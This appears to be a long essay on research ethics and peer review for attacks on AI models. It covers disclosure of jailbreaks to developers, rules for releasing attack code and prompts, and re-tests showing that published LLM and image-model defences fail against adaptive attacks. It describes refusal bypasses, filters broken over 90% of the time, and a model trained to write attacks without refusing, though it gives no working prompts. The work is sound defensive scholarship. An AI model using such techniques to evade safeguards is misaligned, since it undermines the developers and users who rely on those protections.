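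The reliability figures support this caution. If flags often led to rejection, authors would lose papers over concerns that another committee would probably never have raised. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a rejection was fair. After the 2020 pilot, Computational Complexity objected that nobody outside the process could judge the criteria behind the four rejections, and warned against rejecting papers because reviewers dislike their research questions. This is a particular concern for attack researchers, whose work produces results that somebody won't like. Rejection may also achieve little if the attack is already online as a preprint.

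But advice comes too late to prevent some harms. If the chatbot paper appears with its working prompts, teaching its authors to be more careful next time won't help the company's customers. A condition would stop the conference from publishing the prompts, and the eight conditional papers of 2021 suggest that authors will usually comply. Unlike an outright rejection, a condition also gives authors a way to save a good paper.

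How firm a rule should be depends on whether reviewers can apply it consistently. "Discuss misuse adequately" would be a poor condition of acceptance, because ethics reviewers disagree on a very similar question in about a third of papers. It is mostly a matter of fact whether the authors have told the company whose system they attacked, or whether the appendix contains working prompts. NeurIPS could enforce rules about such facts and leave the question of whether the research was worth the risk to discussion. The chairs would need to allow exceptions, for example when a system has no identifiable owner.

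Firm rules also need a fairer way of choosing papers than relying on reviewers to flag them. Bengio and colleagues recommended automatic screening early in the process. Their own keyword searches, run late in the process, had worked for withdrawn datasets, which have distinctive names, and for subjects such as face generation. Attack papers are also easy to find by keyword, but there are far too many to send to ethics review. The title search in *Adversarial for Good?* picked out 8% of accepted papers, many of them irrelevant. The same share of the 2025 submissions would be about 1,700 papers, enough to occupy almost 700 ethics reviewers, whereas NeurIPS had 396 in 2023.

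A conference could use a narrower screen that flags only papers attacking a named commercial service, and ask their authors whether they have told the service's owner and whether the paper contains working prompts. A program, or a language model that the conference controls, could find these papers, and the area chair could read the answers. Only the difficult cases would then need an ethics reviewer, preferably one who knows security. Some authors would avoid the screen by leaving out the service's name, but an ordinary reviewer would have good reason to ask which service they had attacked.

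## Reporting flaws to developers and releasing attack code

Authors who find a way to make a company's chatbot misbehave have found a flaw that its users would want fixed and that criminals could exploit. They have to decide whether the flaw affects a system in use, whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, and what code, prompts or data to release. They often make many of these decisions before a reviewer sees the paper, so a conference influences them mainly through rules they read in advance. The most detailed rules come from four security conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

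Software researchers have about three decades of experience with coordinated disclosure. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, cites evidence that reports from outsiders improve security and lead companies to release patches much sooner. However, existing disclosure practices offer no precedent for many flaws specific to machine learning.

### Is anyone exposed?

An attack on an image classifier that the authors trained for the experiment puts nobody at risk, and there is no developer to warn. A jailbreak tested only on open-weight models is a harder case, because it may also work on commercial services that the authors never tried. They can check this with far fewer requests than they would need to measure a success rate. If the attack works on 30% of requests and each try is independent, the chance that ten tries all fail is under 3% (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

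USENIX asks researchers who test a live service to consider the provider's costs and the effect on other customers, look for ways to scale the experiment down, and weigh the risks before they break the service's terms. Researchers may fear that a company will ban them for trying the attack they are reporting. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test AI systems in good faith.

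The security conferences' disclosure rules concern vulnerabilities, but none specifies whether a jailbreak is one. IEEE S&P's call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, covers "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which seems broad enough to include jailbreaks. Reporting even a small variation on a famous jailbreak takes only an email, and the developer could at least add the prompts to its own tests, though authors may feel that it has nothing to learn from them.

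### Weaknesses that many models share

One company usually owns the faulty code when ordinary software has a flaw, but a jailbreak may work on models from several companies and on hundreds of products built on those models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes coordination centres that would use tags to send reports to subscribers. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity. For widespread flaws, USENIX already suggests going through a disclosure coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

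Warning more developers makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 developers had a 2% chance of leaking the report (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Authors can limit the harm from a leak by sending most developers a description and a few examples, and giving the full attack code only to those who need it to build a defence.

When a model's weights are open, the developer can release an improved version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Attackers with their own copy hardly need a jailbreak. Those at risk are the businesses that run the model as a public service, and they could protect themselves with a filter if they knew about the attack. Nobody has a full list of these businesses, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them all.

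### How long to wait

The earlier comparison between publishing a flaw and keeping quiet left out the option of a private warning. If a fix takes *D* months and the authors wait *W* months after warning the developer, publication leaves users exposed for

max(0, *D* − *W*)

months. A three-month wait is long enough for a three-month fix, although attackers may find the flaw themselves in the meantime. If the fix takes 27 months, the same wait leaves 24 months of exposure. If nobody knows how to fix the flaw, waiting only postpones the exposure, and the businesses that could have added a filter go without a warning.

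For many jailbreaks, the developer can block the reported prompts within days, but the weakness in the model's training may last until the next version or beyond. It seems reasonable for authors to wait until the prompts are blocked before publishing, but not until the weakness is fixed. The paper should then state that the developer has blocked the reported examples, not that it has fixed the flaw.

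Neither NeurIPS nor any of the four security conferences sets a deadline for developers to respond to a reported flaw. USENIX expects authors to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, and to justify any delay by the interests of users or the public. The NeurIPS code of ethics defers to the system owner's disclosure procedure. This addresses the 2021 ethics chairs' complaint about inadequate warning, but it lets the company with the faulty product decide, without any limit, how long everyone else stays uninformed.

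The conference calendar strongly affects how long developers have to fix flaws before they are published. In the second 2026 cycle of IEEE S&P, authors submitted papers by 13 November 2025, had to disclose flaws to developers by the rebuttal deadline of 17 February, and submitted final versions for immediate publication by 17 April. Disclosing on the last permitted day could have left a developer only 59 days. At USENIX, authors in the first cycle submitted by 26 August 2025 and, if accepted, could request an embargo until the conference opened on 12 August 2026, so a developer warned on the day of submission could have had almost a year.

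### Preprints and anonymous reviewers

These deadlines do not protect the developer's time to fix a flaw if the authors post a preprint first, because the preprint makes the flaw public. USENIX and IEEE S&P allow preprints during review, and NDSS tolerates but does not encourage them. At ICLR, where submissions become public, authors need to warn the developer before they submit.

Conference rules can also discourage authors from warning the public about a flaw. NDSS prohibits authors from widely advertising a paper under review, so that reviewers don't learn who wrote it. IEEE S&P has a similar rule but lets authors ask the chairs for an exception, which they would need if criminals had started using the flaw.

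Anonymity makes it hard for reviewers to check whether authors have reported a flaw to the affected company. A reviewer who looks up a flaw in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, might find out who reported it, so IEEE S&P asks authors to leave full CVE identifiers out of submissions. Reviewers have to trust that the company knows, unless the chairs ask to see its reply in confidence.

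Some reviewers also work for the companies that receive these reports. Under USENIX rules, a committee member has a conflict of interest if they can identify the authors from an earlier conversation about the work. IEEE S&P and NDSS forbid authors from contacting committee members about a submission. Sending the report to the company's official reporting address is safer than writing to a friend on its security team who may be reviewing for the conference.

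Authors also cannot assume that a confidential submission will stay confidential. In January 2026, ACM CCS (2026) announced that a security breach in HotCRP, the website that handles its submissions, had let outsiders download about 500 PDFs and attachments. If any of those papers described an unreported flaw, the intruders learned of it before the developer. This is a good reason to disclose flaws before submission, as USENIX requires by default, rather than wait for the rebuttal.

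### What the venues require

Security conferences adopted ethics rules gradually. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues), a study of 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers, found the first mention of ethics in USENIX's 2013 call. Interest grew after IEEE S&P in 2021 accepted a paper whose authors had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without its developers' consent. The authors withdrew the paper. Their university's ethics board had decided that the work didn't count as research on human subjects, which shows why approval from such a board isn't enough.

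The table compares the current rules, including those in ACM CCS's *Call for Papers*.

| Venue | Ethics discussion | Reducing harm | Telling the developer | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS code of ethics | Known or expected consequences, in the checklist or a section; no stakeholder analysis | Protection against security risks; safeguards when releasing high-risk models | Follow the owner's procedure | Violating the code |
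| USENIX 2026 | Compulsory appendix analysing everyone affected, unless authors justify another approach | List harms reduced and harms that remain | Before submission, unless authors justify a delay | A missing or inadequate appendix; unjustified failure to disclose |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | Compulsory section, which may be "None"; no stakeholder analysis | Steps taken or planned to deal with a vulnerability | By the rebuttal deadline, preferably before submission | Serious ethical or legal concerns, including failure to disclose |
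| ACM CCS 2026 | Compulsory appendix if the work raises concerns; USENIX's policy gives the details | Steps to minimise harm | An example of such a step; USENIX's policy gives the details | A missing appendix where the work needs one |
| NDSS 2026 | Optional section, but authors must anticipate harm | Address possible harm from the research and its publication | For a high-impact flaw, report it or at least discuss a plan | Inadequate treatment of ethics, whatever the scientific merit |

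USENIX asks the most of authors. In its stakeholder analysis, they describe the possible harm to everyone the research or its publication might affect, including companies and the researchers themselves, and what they did about it. They then explain separately why they did the research and why they decided to publish it. They must also say whom they told about a flaw and what came of it. This last requirement may be the most useful for an attack paper, because a reviewer can see at once whether the authors have met it.

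IEEE S&P has since moved closer to USENIX. Its 2027 call, *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, says authors who develop new kinds of attack should discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. Every author must also fill in an ethics field on the submission form. The disclosure deadline hasn't changed. The conference has no conditional acceptance, so its reviewers can't make acceptance depend on the authors warning the developer, as the NeurIPS chairs could, but they may treat a failure to warn the developer as a reason to reject the paper.

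At security conferences with ethics committees, the committees only advise and the program chairs decide, much as at NeurIPS. According to Hantke and colleagues, when USENIX made the ethics section compulsory in 2025, it rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked one. Several of the researchers they interviewed warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, such as having a chatbot write the section. The NeurIPS checklist can also encourage mere compliance.

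### What authors did before the new rules

The most detailed evidence on disclosure concerns AI agents that break into computer systems. In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, revised 2026), Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented such agents. They found 35 through an index of published research and 19 by following citations to two early papers, one of them their own. Happe coded each paper on eleven questions. Two language models then coded the papers too, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

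In 31 of the 54 papers (57%), the authors recognised that others could misuse their work, but only 8 papers (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. A mitigation counted if the authors reported a flaw or bypass to the company concerned, restricted access to the code for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI agents. Including general advice, such as securing one's systems, raises the share to about a third. By contrast, 91% of the papers described laboratory precautions, such as isolating the agent from other computers, which protect the experiment but don't stop anyone who later obtains the agent from misusing it.

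In nine papers, the researchers bypassed a model's refusals so that it would carry out the hacking, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. Researchers on three other papers did contact providers about dangerous abilities they had observed. Only one team found a new flaw in ordinary software, and they reported it to the vendor. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see a bypass as a by-product of their experiment rather than a finding. Some may also have reported the bypass privately without mentioning it, or used a trick that every provider already knew.

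These papers mostly use models to attack computers, so they are only partly comparable with jailbreak papers. Jailbreak authors have less excuse for not reporting a bypass, since it is their main result. Still, papers on hacking agents aren't the only ones that don't mention disclosure. Lent and colleagues found that none of the 80 language-processing papers they reviewed reported coordinated disclosure either.

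Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether the rules work, but it gives a baseline for judging them. Only 20 papers had the separate ethics section that USENIX and IEEE S&P now require. Happe and Cito expect that authors could satisfy most of the new requirements by describing harms without doing anything to prevent them. Peer review doesn't seem to have helped much before the rules, either. The 19 preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the 35 published papers, and they included every paper that reported a flaw to a vendor or restricted access for security reasons. With so few papers, these differences could be due to chance.

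*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that covers security research as a whole. It reviewed all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them (73%). Most of those 839 papers presented theory, proofs, system designs or ways of detecting flaws, and did not report specific vulnerabilities or study people. Many may have had few ethical issues to discuss, and none of the conferences required a discussion of ethics at the time.

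The overall figure seems about right. Hantke and colleagues used a program to search the same year's papers for words related to ethics and found them in 22.3%, compared with 27.3% in the manual count. After the first 460 papers, only one person coded each paper in the manual count, though the lead author checked a random 10% of the total.

Disclosure was one of the topics authors discussed most often, appearing in 257 papers. But Sri Ramulu and colleagues don't report how many papers reported a flaw and didn't mention disclosure, which we would need to know to judge the field. They also don't separate attacks on AI models from other security work.

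### What to release

Other researchers need an attack's code to check the results and to use the attack as a fair baseline, and developers need it to test whether a fix works. The code is similarly useful to attackers. Fang and colleagues' agents built attacks that succeeded more often when given the original code, which makes the attacks more useful as baselines but also more dangerous. Since agents can often build attacks without the code, withholding it probably gives defenders less time than it used to.

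Authors can release some parts of their work and withhold others. They can usually publish the judge's code, the human labels, the baseline settings and the success rate for each request, which would let readers find many of the errors that reviewers miss and would help attackers very little. Prompts that work on a live service are riskier to release, but most of that risk ends once the developer blocks them. A program that writes new prompts stays dangerous for longer, because its user can generate more after the developer blocks the first batch.

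Withholding attack prompts can achieve very little if the model that wrote them is released, because anyone who can run that model can have it write new ones. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three commercial models with a language model that he had trained to write attacks without refusing. He withheld the attack prompts under his disclosure policy but listed the attacking model, code and scores for release. The release helps others check the judges, which was one of his main aims.

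Hacking agents carry a further risk because users can replace the underlying model with a better one, so code that is harmless today may become dangerous without anyone changing it. Happe and Cito examined 54 papers and found only 2 whose authors acknowledged that future models would make abuse easier. Researchers released the code for 21 of the papers and printed attack prompts in another 6. They withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons in 4, and didn't mention its availability in the other 23. Those who released code or prompts recognised the risk of misuse more often than the rest (70% against 44%), so awareness alone doesn't seem to stop researchers from releasing them.

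A venue's rules can make it easier or harder to withhold dangerous material. USENIX asks for code and data at submission, but accepts an explanation instead if releasing them would let people use an attack before defences are in place. If authors do supply the code, the paper is accepted only on the condition that the code stays publicly available. Authors who want to keep attack code private may therefore also have to withhold it from reviewers, who then can't check it for mistakes.

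ACM CCS has a better policy than NeurIPS for code that authors can't fully share. It treats code as confidential during review, limits access to the assigned committee members, and encourages authors who can't share everything to submit a partial or redacted version. After acceptance, it encourages authors to make the code permanently available but doesn't appear to require this. NeurIPS asks for enough information to reproduce the results and for safeguards on risky models, and leaves authors to reconcile the two requests.

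In a gated release, authors share the risky parts of their work only with people they have approved, perhaps after verifying their identities and having them agree to conditions. Happe, Cito and Wachter recommend gated release for the attack components of defensive research in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). They also want venues to require an assessment of how much the work helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards it has, how easily others could deploy it, and whether the authors could undo a release.

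Restricting access to attack code also creates problems. Somebody has to answer requests for years after the student who wrote the code has left, and one careless recipient can make the code public for good. Well-known laboratories will get approval more easily than an unaffiliated researcher or a small university, although they may not be better at finding mistakes. A conference or an independent archive could handle requests more consistently than the authors, who have a reason to turn away someone hoping to prove them wrong.

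A staged release restricts access by time rather than by identity. The developer gets the full attack first, then the public gets the paper and the scoring code, and the prompts and attack program follow once a defence is in place. This works well for a service that its developer can update, but with open weights the old copies stay vulnerable, so there may never be a safe time to release the rest. Authors who choose a staged release should name a date or an event, such as the developer's retirement of the affected model, because nobody can hold them to a promise to release the code "in due course".

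## Correcting attack and defence papers after publication

Once a paper and its code are public, other researchers can spend months testing claims that reviewers had weeks to judge. In this field, they have mostly re-tested defences. The results also matter for attack papers, because an attack looks impressive when it beats a defence that researchers believed was strong.

### How a defence passes with a weak test

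Researchers who propose a defence usually test it by attacking it themselves. If the attack rarely succeeds, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. They also have little reason to keep looking for a better attack, because they want their defence to work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two common kinds of weak test for language models. Some researchers replay a fixed list of jailbreaks that worked on older models. Others run a general-purpose attack with little compute and don't adapt it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers who propose a defence can report, at most, that they tried hard to break it and failed.

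Reviewers seldom learn how hard the authors tried to make their attacks succeed. NeurIPS lets reviewers run submitted code but doesn't vet it, and recommends using an isolated environment in case the code is unsafe. Running the code may not help, since a faulty test will produce the same faulty number. A reviewer would have to change the test, which means designing an attack during the review period.

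Readers can spot some signs of a weak test in the paper itself. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several for image models. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% in that case means the attack isn't working properly. An attacker with full access to the model also shouldn't do worse than one without it.

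### Victories over weak defences

Suppose a paper tests its new filter on a list of old jailbreak prompts and reports that only 2% get past. A year later, an attack paper reports a 95% success rate against the same filter. If an older attack would have reached 90% when adapted to the filter, the new method accounts for only 5 points of the 93-point gap.

Attack authors can avoid this mistake by putting as much effort into adapting the baseline to the defence as they put into their own attack. They can also run both attacks with the defence switched off. If an attack succeeds about as often either way, the defence had no effect, and beating it is no achievement. Nasr and colleagues found something close to this with three defences that add instructions to the model's prompt. The same kinds of attack worked with and without these defences.

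A reviewer who asks for results on three more published defences may therefore get a longer list of victories and learn very little.

### Re-tests from 2018 to 2025

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They excluded two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed to resist only less informed attackers. Seven of the nine appeared strong because they made the model's gradients useless to standard attacks, without making the model robust. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, under each original paper's threat model. One of the other two defences trained its model on adversarial examples, and the team's attacks didn't contradict its claims.

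Defence papers then began to include tests that looked better. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers used an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and broke all of them at least partly. Most added no robustness. The team contacted every defence's authors before submitting the paper, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

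Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original defence papers. Many of the original authors had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence. A reviewer who had learned to ask for an adaptive attack could easily get one that didn't seriously test the defence, much as authors can tick a checklist box without changing an experiment.

In 2024, IEEE S&P accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre that reported a mathematically impossible result. The test images were handwritten digits, with each pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. That is enough to turn every image the same plain grey, so a model can only guess among the ten digits, and its accuracy under attack can't exceed 10%. The paper reported over 60%. On another dataset, it reported 94% accuracy under attack and only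 83% without one. The authors attributed this to the defence removing noise from the inputs. Carlini (2024) replied in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that, in that case, leaving the inputs unchanged would have been a stronger attack than those in the paper.

Reviewers could have caught both problems without opening the code. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) gave GPT-4 a published checklist for testing defences and a screenshot of the paper. GPT-4 identified both problems, although Carlini had told it which passage or figure to look at.

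The cause was a mistake in the code that tested the defence. Carlini corrected one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Sabre's authors accepted this result but added a component that the paper had never described. Carlini broke the new version, then a third and a fourth. On the digits, the second version did worse than the added component would have done alone. This account is Carlini's, but anyone can check the arithmetic about the grey image.

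Sabre's paper also had faulty comparisons. One baseline was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had broken, and according to Carlini, Sabre's authors knew this and didn't mention it. The paper also included a faulty implementation of adversarial training, the standard method of training a model on attacked examples. Attacks succeeded against this implementation more than 70% of the time, compared with about 11% for a correct version. An attack paper that reused it would have reported a high success rate that came from a programming error.

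Nasr and colleagues extended the re-tests to language models. They picked twelve recent defences to cover four approaches: added instructions, extra training, filters, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. At least four had passed review, at NeurIPS, ICML, ACL and IEEE S&P. Others were preprints or commercial filters, and one was advice on a website, so conference reviewers weren't responsible for all twelve.

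The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences. In the re-test, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 71% of the time against one filter. The researchers checked the successes by hand, in case the attacks had merely fooled the judge. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who collectively beat every defence they were given. On a selected subset of those tests, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

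These results come from tests with a strong attacker who had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to the filter's confidence score. One of the hidden checks failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who had read the paper. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop casual attackers. The original papers wrongly presented resistance to old prompts as resistance to people who would try new ones.

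### Why nobody knows the error rate

These re-tests don't show that nearly all published defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they selected, but they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. If they had drawn the thirteen at random, breaking all of them would have been good evidence that at least 79% of such defences could be broken (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). They did report every defence they had selected, so they didn't leave out any they had failed to break.

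Carlini's case is even less representative, since he investigated a paper whose figures were impossible. Suppose a conference publishes 100 defences and 30 have worthless tests. A researcher who reads all 100 and re-tests the 12 most suspicious could break every one, and readers who saw only those 12 would think that all the defences had worthless tests, when only 30% did.

Publication adds another bias, because a successful attack on a defence is much easier to publish than a failed one. A failure, even after a month of trying, may only mean that the attack was poor.

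The 2018 study comes closest to giving a failure rate for defences, because it covered every defence of one kind at one conference. Its figure of seven in nine (78%) applies only to a small group of image defences from a single year. None of the re-tests measured how often attack papers are wrong, but the reproduction of 30 jailbreaks by Fang and colleagues suggests that published attack results hold up much better, at least under the original papers' definitions of success.

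The re-tests also can't show how well reviewers choose between defences, because they don't cover rejected papers. ICLR's public record would allow a better study. Researchers could draw 30 accepted and 30 rejected defence papers at random, spend the same number of days attacking each, and publish every outcome, including failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated, but agents have since taken over much of the programming work, so running 60 re-tests no longer seems unreasonable.

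### What a reader can do about an error

The obvious first step in correcting a paper is to write to its authors. This worked well for Tramèr and colleagues but badly for Carlini, who sent Sabre's authors six emails in six weeks asking for details of their latest fix. He then asked the IEEE S&P program chairs for help, without success, and published his account two weeks before the conference.

Some defences are hard to refute because their authors don't state their claims precisely. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) recall Carlini's complaint that InstaHide's authors called their method private without defining the word, so nobody could say what would count as breaking it. A reviewer who insists on a precise threat model makes later correction possible, even if they can't test the defence.

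ICLR also lets readers post public comments beside a submission, but Schaeffer and colleagues think these attract few readers and carry little weight. Their example is a 2025 submission that, according to a comment by Schaeffer, had suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair rejected it, but someone more senior overruled the decision and ICLR gave the paper a special mention. Commenting may also be unavailable when it is needed, as when ICLR froze its 2026 discussion after the leak. Blogs and social media reach more people, but nobody independent checks the criticism, and well-known critics may win the argument because they have more followers.

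A new paper carries more authority. ICML published the 2018 re-test, NeurIPS published the 2020 one, and USENIX accepted the one by Nasr and colleagues for its 2026 symposium. But the original paper stays unchanged, and people who find it may never see the refutation.

Asking the conference for a correction or retraction is the least promising route. NeurIPS lets authors make minor changes for a short time after the conference. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way for others to attach a correction. They add that authors rarely withdraw a paper after acceptance, even when they admit a mistake.

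Conferences have procedures for misconduct. Under NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024), program chairs investigate and recommend sanctions, the board decides, and the accused can appeal. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication status for violating its code of ethics. The integrity policy defines misrepresentation as a false statement of fact, which, read literally, could include an honest error, but the procedure is designed to punish people and has no step for correcting a paper. Most researchers who publish a weak test have not been dishonest, and accusing them of misconduct would be unfair and a poor way to get their help.

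The treatment of invented references shows how uneven this system is. Jessica's *Machine learning research is not serious research* cites an analysis that found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with one or more invented references. NeurIPS and ICLR both treat such references as grounds for rejection or retraction, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. A defence paper could therefore be retracted over a false citation that misleads hardly anyone, but stay published after somebody shows that the defence doesn't work.

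### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that machine learning conferences set up a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track. It would accept papers showing that published work is wrong or misleading, including work whose experiments can be reproduced but don't support the conclusions. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous and constructive, and whether its subject mattered. The criticised authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper.

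Schaeffer and colleagues want a separate track for critiques partly because ordinary reviewers may not care about the paper being criticised, or may have ties to its authors. Critiques also need different rules, because reviewers should check that the original authors have had a chance to answer, and anonymity may be impossible if the evidence includes a public exchange with them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal rests largely on anecdotes, because little research exists on what happens to critiques.

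The objection that important refutations already get published seems largely right for defences, as the three re-tests in major venues show. Breaking a defence counts as a new attack, so reviewers can see it as original research. But someone who discovers that a famous jailbreak's judge counted useless answers as successes has only a lower success rate to report, not a new method. A refutations track would therefore probably do more to correct attack papers than defence papers.

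Some people may also fear that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues would reject complaints about minor details and require critics to discuss the research, not the people. They would also consider how influential the criticised paper is, which would protect obscure researchers from being picked on but leave errors in little-read papers uncorrected.

Refutations can be wrong too. One group reported that a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" wasn't robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues say their proposed refutations track would need strict review, possibly with several rounds of discussion and a special role for the original authors. Those authors know their code best but also have the most to lose, so an area chair should take their objections seriously without giving the authors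 a veto.

Another weakness of the proposal is that the track would need reviewers from the same pool as ordinary review. Its authors think conferences can't fix ordinary review, partly because that pool has too few qualified reviewers. Their partial answer is that critics could spend months on a paper before submitting a critique. Reviewers would then check a detailed argument about one known claim instead of searching a new paper for unknown mistakes.

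### What NeurIPS adopted in 2026

NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track (Schaeffer and colleagues, NeurIPS proceedings), but none of the three conferences appears to have created a track like it. The closest is an experiment at NeurIPS 2026, whose *Call for Reproducibility Papers* made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, an official track. *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the field's usual demand for novelty gives researchers little reward for reproducing results, and describes a careful but unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a result as a genuine contribution.

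The "Negative Results" contribution type is also new in 2026.

| | Proposed refutations track | Reproducibility track, NeurIPS 2026 | Negative Results type, NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Challenge published claims, including conclusions drawn from sound experiments | Test whether published claims can be reproduced or extended | Explain a surprising negative finding |
| Work it can examine | Influential machine learning papers | Papers from 2025 onwards in leading conferences and journals | Any important question; no target paper needed |
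| Review | By the conference, with the original authors involved | By the journal TMLR, then a brief check that the paper fits the track | By main-track reviewers, using the usual form |
| Publication | At the conference, linked to the original | In TMLR, with a presentation at NeurIPS | In the NeurIPS proceedings |

The reproducibility track could accept a paper showing that a recent jailbreak's success rate depends on a faulty judge. The track comes too late for Sabre, which dates from 2024. It is unclear whether the track would accept a study that reproduces a defence's published figures exactly and then breaks the defence with a better attack. The call invites work on whether claims generalise, so its authors could argue that the defence's robustness doesn't generalise to new attacks.

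NeurIPS accepts a paper under its Negative Results type only if it analyses the result in depth, changes how people approach an important question, and contradicts a popular belief. The paper needn't offer a remedy, but reporting that an experiment failed isn't enough. NeurIPS (2026) gives two examples: a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and a study that overturned the usual explanation of why deep learning works on new data. Neither is a refutation of one particular paper. If the main contribution is an evaluation, NeurIPS directs authors to its Evaluations & Datasets track, even when the finding is negative.

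A re-test showing that a whole family of defences fails for one unexpected reason might qualify. A re-test of one defence would be unlikely to, because after the failures shown in 2018 and 2020, few reviewers will be surprised by another. Its authors would probably do better to submit it as a general paper about a new attack. They have to choose the type before submitting, because they can't change it afterwards and NeurIPS rejects duplicate submissions under different types.

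The type could be more useful to someone who attacks a well-known defence and can't break it. Most people in the field now expect defences to fail, so a strong one would be a surprise. The authors would still have to explain why their attacks failed and convince reviewers that the attacks were good.
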